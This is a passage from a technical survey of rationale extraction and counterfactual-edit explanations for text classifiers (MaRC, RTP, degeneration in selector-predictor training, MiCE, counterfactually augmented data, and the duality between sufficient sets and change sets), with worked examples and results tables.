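*Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) adapts SPECTRA, which only sets a maximum number of words, to select an exact number. It tests this design with and without a reward for selecting adjacent words. On the beer reviews, overlap with human annotations averaged 0.63 with the reward and 0.42 without it. The annotations cover whole sentences, which gives an advantage to a method that favours neighbouring words.

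### Fitting a mask to a finished classifier

SPECTRA still trains a selector and a predictor together. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) start from an ordinary, already trained classifier. They had published their method, MaRC, in 2023 and posted this paper as a preprint in August 2025.

MaRC leaves the classifier's weights alone and uses gradient descent to adjust a mask for one text at a time. Each mask value λ blends a word with a padding token, a filler that the classifier has learned to ignore. With λ = 0.8, the classifier receives 80% of the word's numerical representation and 20% of the filler's. A second version of the text, the complement, reverses these shares. For a label c, the program minimizes

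−log p(c | kept text) + log p(c | complement) + α · (average λ)² − β · average(log σ)

The first two terms favour masks that put the evidence for the label in the selected text and not in the complement. The third keeps the mask small. The last uses σ, which controls how far each word affects its neighbours, to favour longer passages.

Each word has a weight w as well as a σ. The word adds w · exp(−d²/σ) to the total of any word d places away, and the sigmoid function turns each total into a mask value between 0 and 1. Suppose "great" in "The acting is great and the score is superb" has w = 3 and σ = 2, while every other word has w = −1 and a σ so small that the word affects only its own total. The mask value is then 0.95 for "great", 0.69 for the adjacent words "is" and "and", and 0.36 for the words two places away. Without the influence of "great", all four neighbours would have a value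 of 0.27.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues marked up, using more complete human marks that other researchers later added to the test reviews. The classifier was a version of BERT, a pretrained language model, and labelled 96.5% of the test reviews correctly. MaRC's overlap with the human marks was 0.473, while the other methods for explaining the same classifier reached at most 0.436. Without the complement term, MaRC's overlap fell to 0.396.

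MaRC did less well on faithfulness. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and measures how each one changes the output, was better at finding both words that preserved the prediction and words whose removal damaged it. MaRC's lead on plausibility also warrants some caution, since Brinner and Zarrieß chose its settings by how coherent the selected passages looked. The method is slow too, taking two to three minutes per text.

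### One transformer for labels and masks

In another paper from August 2025, Brinner and Zarrieß train a single transformer, the type of network that BERT uses, to produce the label and the masks in one pass. They call it RTP, short for rationalized transformer predictor. It has a separate mask for each possible label and uses MaRC's formula to spread influence between neighbouring words. Training works as follows:

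1. The model reads the full text and predicts label probabilities and masks. An ordinary classification loss compares the probabilities with the true label.
2. For each true label, the program uses the mask to build a kept text and a complement, as in MaRC.
3. The same model classifies both. The loss rises if it misclassifies the kept text or if the complement still makes the label too probable.
4. The program uses this loss to improve the masks from the first step, but does not train the model to classify the altered texts.

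Leaving out the weights of the individual terms, the objective is to minimize

CE(full text) + Σ [CE(kept text) + max(0, p(c | complement) − α)] + size penalty + smoothness penalty

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the sum runs over the true labels c, and α is the highest probability the complement can assign to the label without a penalty.

Besides the film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß used INAS, a collection of 954 titles and abstracts from papers on invasive species. The labels are ten hypotheses, and a paper can address more than one. The table compares RTP with MaRC and with their transformer version of the 2016 design:

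| Test | 2016 design | MaRC | RTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: label F1 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| Film reviews: word overlap | 0.449 | 0.404 | 0.466 |
| Film reviews: passage overlap | 0.113 | 0.181 | 0.203 |
| Film reviews: drop without selected words | 0.210 | 0.478 | 0.851 |
| Film reviews: drop with only selected words | −0.024 | 0.036 | −0.029 |
| INAS: label F1 | 0.753 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
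| INAS: word overlap | 0.286 | 0.336 | 0.362 |
| INAS: passage overlap | 0.085 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| INAS: drop without selected words | 0.367 | 0.459 | 0.697 |
| INAS: drop with only selected words | −0.052 | 0.040 | 0.088 |

The overlap scores measure agreement with human marks. The drops are changes in the probability of the correct label, so removing the words in a faithful selection should cause a large drop, and keeping only those words should cause a small one. Both measures are averages over 19 selection sizes, from 5% to 95% of the words, which is why MaRC's word overlap differs from the 0.473 in the other paper.

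RTP matched the ordinary classifier's accuracy and had the best overlap with human marks in this comparison. The results are less decisive because RTP's training rewards masks for almost the same properties that the two drop measures test. Brinner and Zarrieß also used agreement with human marks to help decide which version of each trained model to keep, so the marks had some influence even though they were not training labels. The comparison does not include SPECTRA or HardKuma.

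### Whether rationales need a special model

Brinner and Zarrieß conclude from MaRC that extracting rationales does not require a specially trained model. Their MaRC paper did not compare it with such models, but the RTP paper did. On INAS, MaRC reached a word overlap of 0.336, while the best of the five trained rationalizers other than RTP reached 0.296. On the film reviews, the 2016 design was better at finding the marked words, and MaRC was better at finding whole passages. An ordinary classifier can therefore be enough to find passages that resemble the evidence people mark.

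Neither MaRC nor RTP provides the guarantee of a built-in rationale, because in both cases the classifier receives the full text, including the words left out of the explanation. Both methods produce highlights in the sense introduced earlier, even though RTP produces them in the same pass as the label.

Someone could pass MaRC's selected words back to the classifier and use the new prediction instead. On the film reviews, the small average drop of 0.036 suggests the label would usually stay the same. But the classifier was never trained on fragments. MaRC also requires a label to explain before it can select words, and in the experiments it received the correct one.

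## When selector and predictor agree on a meaningless signal

A selector reads the whole review before it picks any words, so it can infer the label and pass it to the predictor through what it selects. Suppose it keeps a full stop when a review is positive and leaves them all out when a review is negative. The predictor soon learns that a full stop means "positive". Its predictions are accurate and the rationale is very short, but a reader learns nothing about the review from it.

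Researchers use the term degeneration for cases where the selector and predictor agree on a meaningless signal. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example in which the selector reduces a beer review to a full stop. Liu and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't indicate how often degeneration happens.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had described an even simpler code, in which the selector keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The 2016 training objective does not discourage such codes, because keeping a single word adds almost no penalty and the prediction loss is as low as it would be for a meaningful rationale.

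### How a full stop comes to predict the label

Degeneration can happen even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Take 100 reviews of each kind, with a full stop in 80 of each, and a selector that keeps one word or punctuation mark per review:

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Reviews that contain a full stop | 80 | 80 | 50% |
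| Selector keeps a full stop, early in training | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Selector keeps a full stop, later in training | 80 | 0 | 100% |

The early imbalance could be an accident of the selector's random starting weights. But three out of four full stops that the predictor receives come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to answer "positive" when it receives one. This rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones, which strengthens the pattern. In the last row, the predictor can label 180 of the 200 reviews correctly by checking for a full stop.

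Let T be the full stop, Y the label, Z the rationale and g the selector. In the data, P(Y = positive | T) = P(Y = positive) = 0.5, so the full stop and the label are independent. Early in training, however, P(Y = positive | Z = T, g) = 0.75. The selector can break this independence because its choice depends on the rest of the review, which reveals the label.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked this step. Researchers estimated the mutual information between rationale and label from pairs the selector produced, as if those pairs reflected only the data. In the example, whether a review contains a full stop carries 0 bits of information about the label, but whether the selector keeps one carries 0.12 bits early in training and 0.61 bits later.

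### Patterns that were already in the data

Other misleading patterns are already in the data, such as the link between praise for a beer's taste and a high smell rating, so an ordinary classifier trained on the full reviews could learn them too. Counting how often a pattern occurs under each label in the full reviews can distinguish these patterns from ones the selector creates. Praise for the taste would be more common in reviews with high smell ratings, while full stops would be about equally common under every label.

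The remedies also differ. Researchers can weaken a pattern in the data by choosing less correlated reviews, as Lei and colleagues did, or by adding counterfactual edits to the training data, but neither step prevents a selector from using full stops as a code. Liu and colleagues ran their beer experiments on the less correlated reviews to study the patterns that selectors create.

### A predictor trained on random fragments

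Liu and colleagues also tested how well a predictor can learn from words chosen without regard to the label. They trained the selector without the prediction loss, using only the terms for length and continuity, so it picked about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments to classify the beer's smell reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a classifier trained on the full texts.

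The fragments seem to have contained too little praise or criticism to reveal the label. When Liu and colleagues passed them to the predictor trained on full texts, it got only about 58% right. Half the training reviews were positive, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The predictor trained on fragments did much worse on validation reviews, which it had not seen in training. This weakens the evidence for a shared code, because a full-stop code would still work on new reviews, where the selector would apply the same rule. The drop suggests instead that the predictor had memorized accidental features of the training fragments. The 58% may also underestimate how much sentiment the fragments contained, since the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments. Still, a predictor that can fit meaningless words this well can reward a selector for choosing them, which starts the loop in the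 table.

### Checking the leftover words

Yu and colleagues proposed a repair in 2019. They added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to classify the text from the words the selector left out. If the selector sends only a full stop, all the praise stays in the leftover text and the complement predictor does well. The selector pays a penalty for this:

max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0)

L is the predictor's loss, Lᶜ is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the required gap between them. Suppose h is 0.5. With a full-stop code, both losses might be 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the rationale contains all the evidence, the complement predictor does no better than chance, and its loss rises to about 0.69. The formula then gives 0.1 − 0.69 + 0.5 = −0.09, so the penalty is 0.

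The same paper introduced an "introspective" selector, which receives the text along with a label predicted by an ordinary classifier. This made predictions more accurate but made it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words. In a review that called a beer "pretty gross" and compared it to swamp water, the introspective selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no". With the complement predictor added, it kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

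Yu and colleagues tested the methods on sentences about appearance, with rationales of eight words on average. The table shows how accurately a classifier could predict the label from the selected words and from the leftover words:

| Method | Selected words | Leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 design with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
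| Introspective selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective selector with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The introspective selector's rationales predicted the label almost as well as the full text, but so did the words it left out. The complement predictor reduced this problem, but the left-out words still predicted the label with 73.6% accuracy, far above chance. On complete reviews, the complement predictor raised the introspective selector's precision from 68.4% to 85.7% when the selector kept 10% of the words.

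This repair does not help with misleading patterns in the data and can make the selector rely on them more, because it pushes the selector to keep every word that predicts the label. In another task, a model had to identify the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about someone working to pay off college loans. The introspective selector with the complement predictor also kept "loans". Yu and colleagues suspect that such words happened to correlate with the labels in the dataset.

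### Sharing an encoder

*FR* (2022) instead has the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns each word into a numerical representation. The encoder must process both full texts for the selector and rationales for the predictor. This is meant to give the predictor information about the full text and keep it from overfitting to uninformative fragments.

*Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) collects results from earlier papers for comparison. With a shared encoder, the F1 score (out of 100) for overlap with human marks rose from 72.3 to 82.8 on beer appearance, from 58.1 to 73.4 on smell and from 65.5 to 67.0 on palate.

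In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argued on philosophical and empirical grounds that rationale models may be less interpretable than people expect, and called for more rigorous evaluation. Liu and colleagues cite their work as evidence that some existing repairs cannot guarantee that they prevent degeneration.

Hu and Yu put the shared encoder to a harder test by planting a code. Before normal training, they taught the selector to use the first word of each review as a signal, keeping it if the label was positive and dropping it otherwise. They stopped when the accuracy of this code reached a chosen level, then trained the selector and predictor together as usual. The table shows the results for palate, with overlap F1 first and prediction accuracy in brackets:

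| Accuracy of planted code | 2016 design | Shared encoder | Hu and Yu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 (59.1%) | 26.5 (73.3%) | 62.1 (82.2%) |
| 60% | 0.2 (85.9%) | 0.2 (67.5%) | 61.5 (87.5%) |
| 65% | 0.2 (83.7%) | 0.3 (85.7%) | 59.6 (83.7%) |
| 70% | 0.2 (84.0%) | 0.4 (86.9%) | 50.4 (83.9%) |
| 75% | 0.2 (80.8%) | 0.2 (83.7%) | 1.1 (82.6%) |
| 80% | 0.2 (81.3%) | 0.2 (83.9%) | 0.2 (86.9%) |

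Once the planted code was 60% accurate, the shared encoder no longer recovered. In one run it predicted 86.9% of labels correctly with rationales that barely overlapped with the human annotations, so good accuracy doesn't show that a rationale is meaningful.

Hu and Yu's own method adds a network that reads the full text and gives each word a weight. Early in training, these weights steer the selector, and random noise makes codes harder to use. Later, the predictor has to match the extra network's predictions. The method held up against stronger codes but failed at 75%.

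The test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a code, but it does reveal a weakness in the overlap measure. The first sentence of a beer review usually describes how the beer looks, so for appearance, the first word counts as a correct choice even when the selector is using it as a code. This is why overlap for appearance stayed above 67 for every method.

### Attacking the code

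In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues try to find the meaningless signal and make it useless by adding an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that will make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and make the predictor label it positive. The attacker will have more trouble if the predictor relies on real praise, because praise is hard to find in most negative reviews.

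With two labels, each round of training works as follows:

1. The selector and the attacker each choose words from the same review.
2. The program updates the selector and predictor to lower the cross-entropy between the true label and the prediction from the selector's words.
3. In the same update, the predictor also learns to give each label a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's words.
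4. The program then holds the selector and predictor fixed and updates the attacker to make the opposite label more probable.

The third step is what Liu and colleagues call instruction. If p is the probability of "positive" that the predictor gives for the attacker's words, the extra loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

If the predictor assigns a full stop a 90% probability of being positive, the loss is 1.20. The loss is lowest at 50%, where it is 0.69, so training pushes the predictor towards that probability.

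Some negative reviews do contain praise, however, and the attacker could teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculated how much damage this could do. Let p₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector picks a certain phrase, and p₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker picks it. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the predictor ends up giving the phrase this probability of being positive:

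1 − p₂ / (2(p₁ + p₂))

For a phrase with shares of 60% and 20%, the result is 0.875. Even with equal shares, the result is 0.75, so the predictor still treats the phrase as positive.

The formula does not depend on what a phrase means. If the selector keeps a full stop in every positive review and the attacker picks one in every negative review, the full stop also ends up at 0.75. The instruction therefore weakens the code but does not remove it. Praise that rarely occurs in negative reviews now gives a more confident prediction than a full stop, so the selector would do better to keep such praise instead.

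### How well the attack works

The attacker flipped a large share of predictions on models trained without the instruction. With the instruction, its success rate fell to around 50%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the predictor answering at random. Adding the method to the shared encoder also raised overlap with human marks in all nine beer tests, by 1.8 to 6.9 points.

Those results all came from single runs with the same random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI*, a separate paper by Liu and colleagues, later tested the attack method again with five seeds. The table shows overlap F1 before and after adding it to the 2016 design:

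| Task | Single run, about 10% of words | Average of five runs, about 15% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 66.5 → 67.1 |
| Beer smell | 63.7 → 66.6 | 65.8 → 67.6 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 → 47.1 | 46.8 → 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 → 36.4 | 35.6 → 36.5 |

The average gains over five runs are much smaller, at about one standard deviation or less. The comparison isn't exact because the rationales have different lengths, but the 13.6-point gain on hotel service almost disappears. That gain may be due largely to the baseline score, which Liu and colleagues copied from *FR* instead of running the 2016 design themselves.

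The attack made training more consistent on beer smell, where the standard deviation fell from 10.4 to 2.5 points. It may therefore be more useful for preventing occasional bad runs than for improving typical ones.

### Replacing the training goal

The attack method still trains the selector to help predict the label. *Breaking Free from MMI* challenges that goal because training for it provides little reward for finding more evidence once the selector has found some.

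Liu and colleagues instead train the selector to maximize the norm, or length, of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the selected words. This vector is the last representation before the network calculates a label. The selector's loss is

−log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

where Enc(Z) is the vector for rationale Z. The predictor still learns from the labels in the usual way.

The reasoning is that a trained network responds strongly to features it has learned to use and weakly to everything else. Its weight matrices usually have low rank, which means that they respond to only some of the possible directions in the input. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small matrix:

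| Input direction | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

An input in the first direction gives an output of length √3, or about 1.73. An input in the last direction gives an output of length 0 because the network has not learned to use that direction. An equal mixture, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), gives a length of about 0.87, so doubling the first component from 0.5 to 1 doubles the length.

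Cross-entropy levels off as the evidence for the correct label grows. If the evidence score doubles from 3 to 6, a sigmoid output raises the label's probability from 95.3% to 99.8%, and the loss falls by only 0.05.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the human-marked words in beer reviews with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were in place, restoring more lowered the cross-entropy only slowly. But the norm grew faster as more marked words were restored.

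They then compared the two training goals, and a combination of both, over five runs:

| Task | Mutual information | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination probably works best because mutual information gives a strong gradient at the start, when the selector has found little evidence, and the norm gives a stronger one later. The gains on appearance and cleanliness are much larger than the variation between runs. The gain on smell is less certain because the runs trained with mutual information varied widely.

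The norm removes the selector's direct incentive to encode the label, since the label no longer appears in its loss. The selected words may still be meaningless, because the predictor still learns from whatever the selector passes to it. If the predictor has already learned to predict the label from full stops, a full stop may also produce a large norm. The experiments compared rationales with human marks after ordinary training, so they don't show whether the norm would help a selector stop using a planted code like Hu and Yu's.

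## MiCE: the smallest edit that changes the prediction

Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE) explains a classifier that is already trained. Ross and colleagues leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so it cannot learn a shared code with a selector. They train a second model, the editor, to rewrite parts of a text until the classifier predicts the contrast label. For a classifier f, a text x and a contrast label c, an edit e must satisfy f(e(x)) = c.

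### What a highlight leaves open

An edit specifies an alternative prediction and shows what text would have led the classifier to make it. A highlight doesn't specify which alternative it rules out, as in the train-station example.

Ross and colleagues give a second example, the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", with the answer "the drawer". Someone who expected "on the bed" needs to know that the pillow case is not in use, and the matching edit deletes "not". For someone who expected "in the laundry hamper", the edit changes "clean" to "dirty". A highlight could mark both "clean" and "not" without showing which word rules out which answer.

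The objection matters less for a classifier with two labels, where there is only one alternative. It also doesn't apply to the contrastive highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg had already defined, which are chosen for a particular alternative. But even those can't show what to write in place of the marked words.

### Training the editor

The editor is T5, a pretrained language model that can fill gaps in a text. In the first stage of MiCE, it learns to restore missing words when it knows the text's label:

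1. For each token, the program calculates the gradient of the classifier's score for the label with respect to the numbers that represent the token. It adds up the absolute values, so gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 give a total of 0.8.
2. It masks the tokens with the highest totals, between 20% and 55% of the text, and puts one placeholder in each gap.
3. It writes the label in front of the text and trains the editor to fill the gaps with the original words.

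For the short film review, the editor might receive the label "positive" and the text "The acting is ___ and the score is ___", and learn to fill the gaps with "great" and "superb". The label helps much more with these gaps than it would with gaps at "the" and "is", which is probably why masking by gradient works better than masking at random.

The labels can be the true ones or the classifier's own predictions. The second option suits people who want to examine a classifier but don't have its labelled training data.

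### One edit, step by step

In the second stage, the program again uses gradients to choose which words to mask, but now gives the editor the contrast label. It decides how much of the text to mask by binary search between 0% and 55%, starting at the midpoint. If an edit changes the prediction, the program tries a smaller share, and otherwise a larger one. It does this four times and samples 15 edits each time.

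Take this 20-word review, which the classifier labels positive: "The acting is great and the score is superb. The plot is thin in places, but I enjoyed every minute." The table follows the search for a negative version, with invented probabilities and the best of the 15 edits at each step:

| Share masked | Words masked | Changes in the best edit | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | 6 | great → wooden, superb → grating, thin → absurd, but → and, enjoyed → hated | 0.99 |
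| 13.8% | 3 | great → dull, superb → grating, enjoyed → endured | 0.96 |
| 6.9% | 1 | enjoyed → endured | 0.31 |
| 10.3% | 2 | great → dull, enjoyed → endured | 0.64 |

In the first row, the editor puts the sixth word, "every", back in its gap. The third edit fails, so the program increases the share again. The smallest successful edit is "The acting is dull and the score is superb. The plot is thin in places, but I endured every minute." It changes two words out of 20, so its distance is 0.10.

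If all four steps had failed, the program would have kept the three edits with the highest probability of "negative" and repeated the search from each, a technique called beam search. MiCE allows three rounds, with 60 edits in the first and up to 180 in each of the others, for at most 420 in total. One edit of an IMDB film review took about 15 seconds on average, and Ross and colleagues tested only 5,000 of the 25,000 test reviews because of the computation required.

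### How large the edits were

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on IMDB, 20 Newsgroups (online posts sorted by topic) and RACE (reading-comprehension questions with four possible answers). The classifiers used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and the contrast label was always the label the classifier ranked second most likely.

Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by the average distance:

| Version | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | RACE |
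|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE, trained with predicted labels | 1.000, 0.173 | 0.992, 0.261 | 0.915, 0.331 |
| MiCE, trained with true labels | 1.000, 0.185 | 0.992, 0.271 | 0.945, 0.335 |
| Random masking in training, predicted labels | 1.000, 0.257 | 0.968, 0.378 | 0.799, 0.440 |
| No training of the editor | 0.995, 0.360 | 0.941, 0.418 | – |

The high flip rates are weak evidence that the editor is good, because the program keeps trying until the classifier changes its answer. On IMDB, even the untrained editor almost always changed the prediction. The edit distances are more informative. MiCE changed about 17% of the words in a film review, compared with about 26% when it was trained with random masking.

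The labels mattered even more than the masking. Without labels in either stage, the average distance on IMDB was 0.369. Using labels only in training lowered it to 0.327, using them only in the search lowered it to 0.362, and using them in both lowered it to 0.173. Apparently, a contrast label helps much in the search only if the editor was also trained with labels.

Validity on IMDB was only 72% when Treviso and colleagues later had a separate classifier judge edits from a modified MiCE.

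The figures in the table date from 2020 and 2021, and T5 and RoBERTa are now old models. Some later systems prompt a large language model to make the edit, and *FitCF* (2025) includes a list of important words in the prompt. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that edits by large language models read naturally but often failed to change the classifier's label.

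### Reviews rewritten by people

People had been making similar edits for a different purpose. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on words that often appear with a label but don't determine it, such as "horror" in negative film reviews. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, they paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,500 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents for it. After checking the revisions, Kaushik and his colleagues kept 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews.

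Some workers replaced adjectives. One instead changed a world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic. Workers also changed ratings, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

The second part of the dataset consists of pairs of a premise and a hypothesis, labeled by whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" implies the hypothesis "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. For each original pair, workers revised the hypothesis once for each of the other two labels and then did the same for the premise, producing four new pairs. Other workers checked the labels, and about 9% of the data was removed.

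Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table shows accuracy for an LSTM, an older kind of network without pretraining, and for BERT:

| Training reviews | LSTM, original | LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
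| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 3,400, half of them revised | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the workers had not changed. BERT lost much less accuracy on the reviews, but on the inference pairs its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when the premise was revised. Guessing would give about 33%.

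These edits change the label that a person would give, whereas a MiCE edit only has to change the classifier's prediction. Ross and colleagues compared human and MiCE edits on 76 film reviews from another collection of human edits, using only reviews where the human edit also changed their classifier's prediction. The average distance was 0.149 for the human edits and 0.179 for the MiCE edits. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that people changed. The classifier may rely on different words than people do, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

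### Finding faults with edits

MiCE can help debug a wrong answer. In a RACE story, Mark flies in his friend George's small plane, which does tricks. Afterward, he thanks George for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The classifier answered that Mark had gone up twice, when the right answer was once. After MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks" and made other edits in the last few sentences, the classifier answered correctly. Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might check whether the classifier has trouble with non-literal language, which a single edit can't confirm.

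MiCE can also help find patterns that a classifier has picked up from its training data. In one very favourable film review, it changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10, and the prediction became negative although the review was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits with a distance of at most 0.05. Relative to how often tokens occurred in the reviews, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" most to make a review negative, and "4/10" most to make one positive.

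The MiCE paper concludes that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. We can't tell from the 902 edits how often this happens, because choosing the smallest edits favours reviews where one or two words decide the label. The problem is that the classifier lets a rating outweigh everything else, not that it uses ratings at all. A rating is evidence for the label, and the workers who revised reviews for Kaushik and colleagues changed ratings too.

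For a harder test, Ross and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw by putting "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of the RACE training texts. The resulting classifier scored 84% on the normal test questions, the same as the original, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. But 17.2% of the MiCE edits contained "interesting to note that". A highlight could not have revealed this in a text without the phrase, because it can only mark words already there.

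### One edit among many

In the worked example, MiCE kept "superb" and changed "great" and "enjoyed". Changing "superb" and "enjoyed" might have worked equally well, but a reader who sees only one edit can't tell. People don't agree on a single edit either. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers to edit. On average, 25.5% of the positions changed by at least one worker were changed by both. This share fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for the longest ones, which offer more places to make a change.

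MiCE also doesn't prove that its edit is the smallest. The search in the example tried changing only "enjoyed", but never only "great". If replacing "great" with "dull" had been enough, the final edit would contain an unnecessary change. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not minimal in the strict sense, which would require that no part of an edit is enough by itself. Checking this fully is rarely practical, because an edit that changes 40 words, about the average for a 230-word film review, contains over a trillion smaller combinations of changes.

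Finding the smallest edit is harder still. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) looks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. If edits can only delete words, a 20-word review has about a million possible versions, and a program could try them all. But if edits can replace words and each position has 10,000 candidates, there are 19 billion ways to change two words.

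Gilo and Markovitch (2022), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a different search on the same IMDB classifier that Ross and colleagues used. On film reviews from the SST dataset, their edits averaged a distance of 0.207, compared with 0.256 for MiCE. On Yelp reviews, MiCE did better, with 0.266 against 0.56. Their search also used more computing power. Since each method beat the other on one dataset, neither can be relied on to find the smallest edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) still uses "minimal" only in a relative sense, for edits that keep more of the original text.

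The result also depends on what the editor learned in training. To change the predicted label of a newsgroup post about New York sports stadiums to "alt", MiCE replaced the Giants and several other teams with "Atheists". Atheism was presumably a common topic under that label in the editor's training data. The edited text gets the label "alt", but a different editor might have found a less peculiar edit that did the same.

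Joshi and He (2021) show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the human editors of the inference pairs have habits too. A premise that describes two children eating pizza entails the hypothesis that two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" creates a contradiction, but so does changing "two" to "three". A classifier that sees only the first kind of edit may learn to check verbs and ignore numbers. In one test, a classifier trained only on edits that inserted words got 67.8% right on pairs where the editor had replaced words, while one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs got 75.2%.

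## When a rationale and a counterfactual must share words, and when they differ

A rationale and a counterfactual edit can explain the same label with different words. For "The acting is great and the score is superb", the rationale was "great", while the edit replaced both "great" and "superb". Could an edit have changed the label without changing the rationale?

If a rationale is enough for the label in a strict sense, it must share at least one word with any edit that changes the label. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this in 2020, along with a stronger result that links the two kinds of explanation. Trained rationalizers use a looser sense of "enough", so their rationales can have no words in common with a successful edit.

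### Sufficient sets and change sets

Let f be the classifier and x a text with a fixed number of positions, each of which can hold any word from a list of candidates.

- A set S of words in x is a sufficient set if f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ that keeps the words of S in their places.
- A set C of words in x is a change set if f(x′) ≠ f(x) for at least one text x′ that differs from x only in the positions of C.

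A set of either kind is minimal if leaving out any of its words would disqualify it. A minimal set isn't always the smallest, since a text can have a minimal sufficient set of one word and another of three.

Every sufficient set shares a word with every change set. Suppose a sufficient set S and a change set C had no word in common. Since C is a change set, some text x′ differs from x only in the positions of C and gets a different label. But x′ still has all the words of S, so it must get the same label as x, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't require minimal sets, so it also covers edits that change more than they need to, as MiCE edits can.

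The stronger result takes three more steps:

1. S is sufficient exactly when replacing words outside S can never change the label. In other words, the words outside S do not form a change set.
2. The words outside S form a change set exactly when some change set lies entirely outside S.
3. So S is sufficient exactly when it touches every change set.

The same argument also works if the two kinds of set are swapped. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with every set in the family. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the change sets, and that the minimal change sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other.

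### Three toy classifiers

The table applies the theorem to three simple rules. In each case, the classifier predicts "positive" if the text meets the rule and "negative" otherwise:

| Review | Rule for "positive" | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting is great and the score is superb | "great" or "superb" is in its place | {great}, {superb} | {great, superb} |
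| The film is not bad | "not" and "bad" are both in place | {not, bad} | {not}, {bad} |
| A great, moving and superb film | at least two of the three praise words are in place | {great, moving}, {great, superb}, {moving, superb} | {great, moving}, {great, superb}, {moving, superb} |

The first rule explains why "superb" appeared in the edit but not in the rationale. Either word alone is enough for a positive label, so a minimal rationale needs only one. An edit has to replace both, because either one left in place would keep the label positive.

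With "not bad", by contrast, the rationale is larger than the counterfactual change, because the rationale needs both words while replacing either one changes the label. In the decision tree for books, likewise, two facts together fixed the prediction and changing one of them reversed it.

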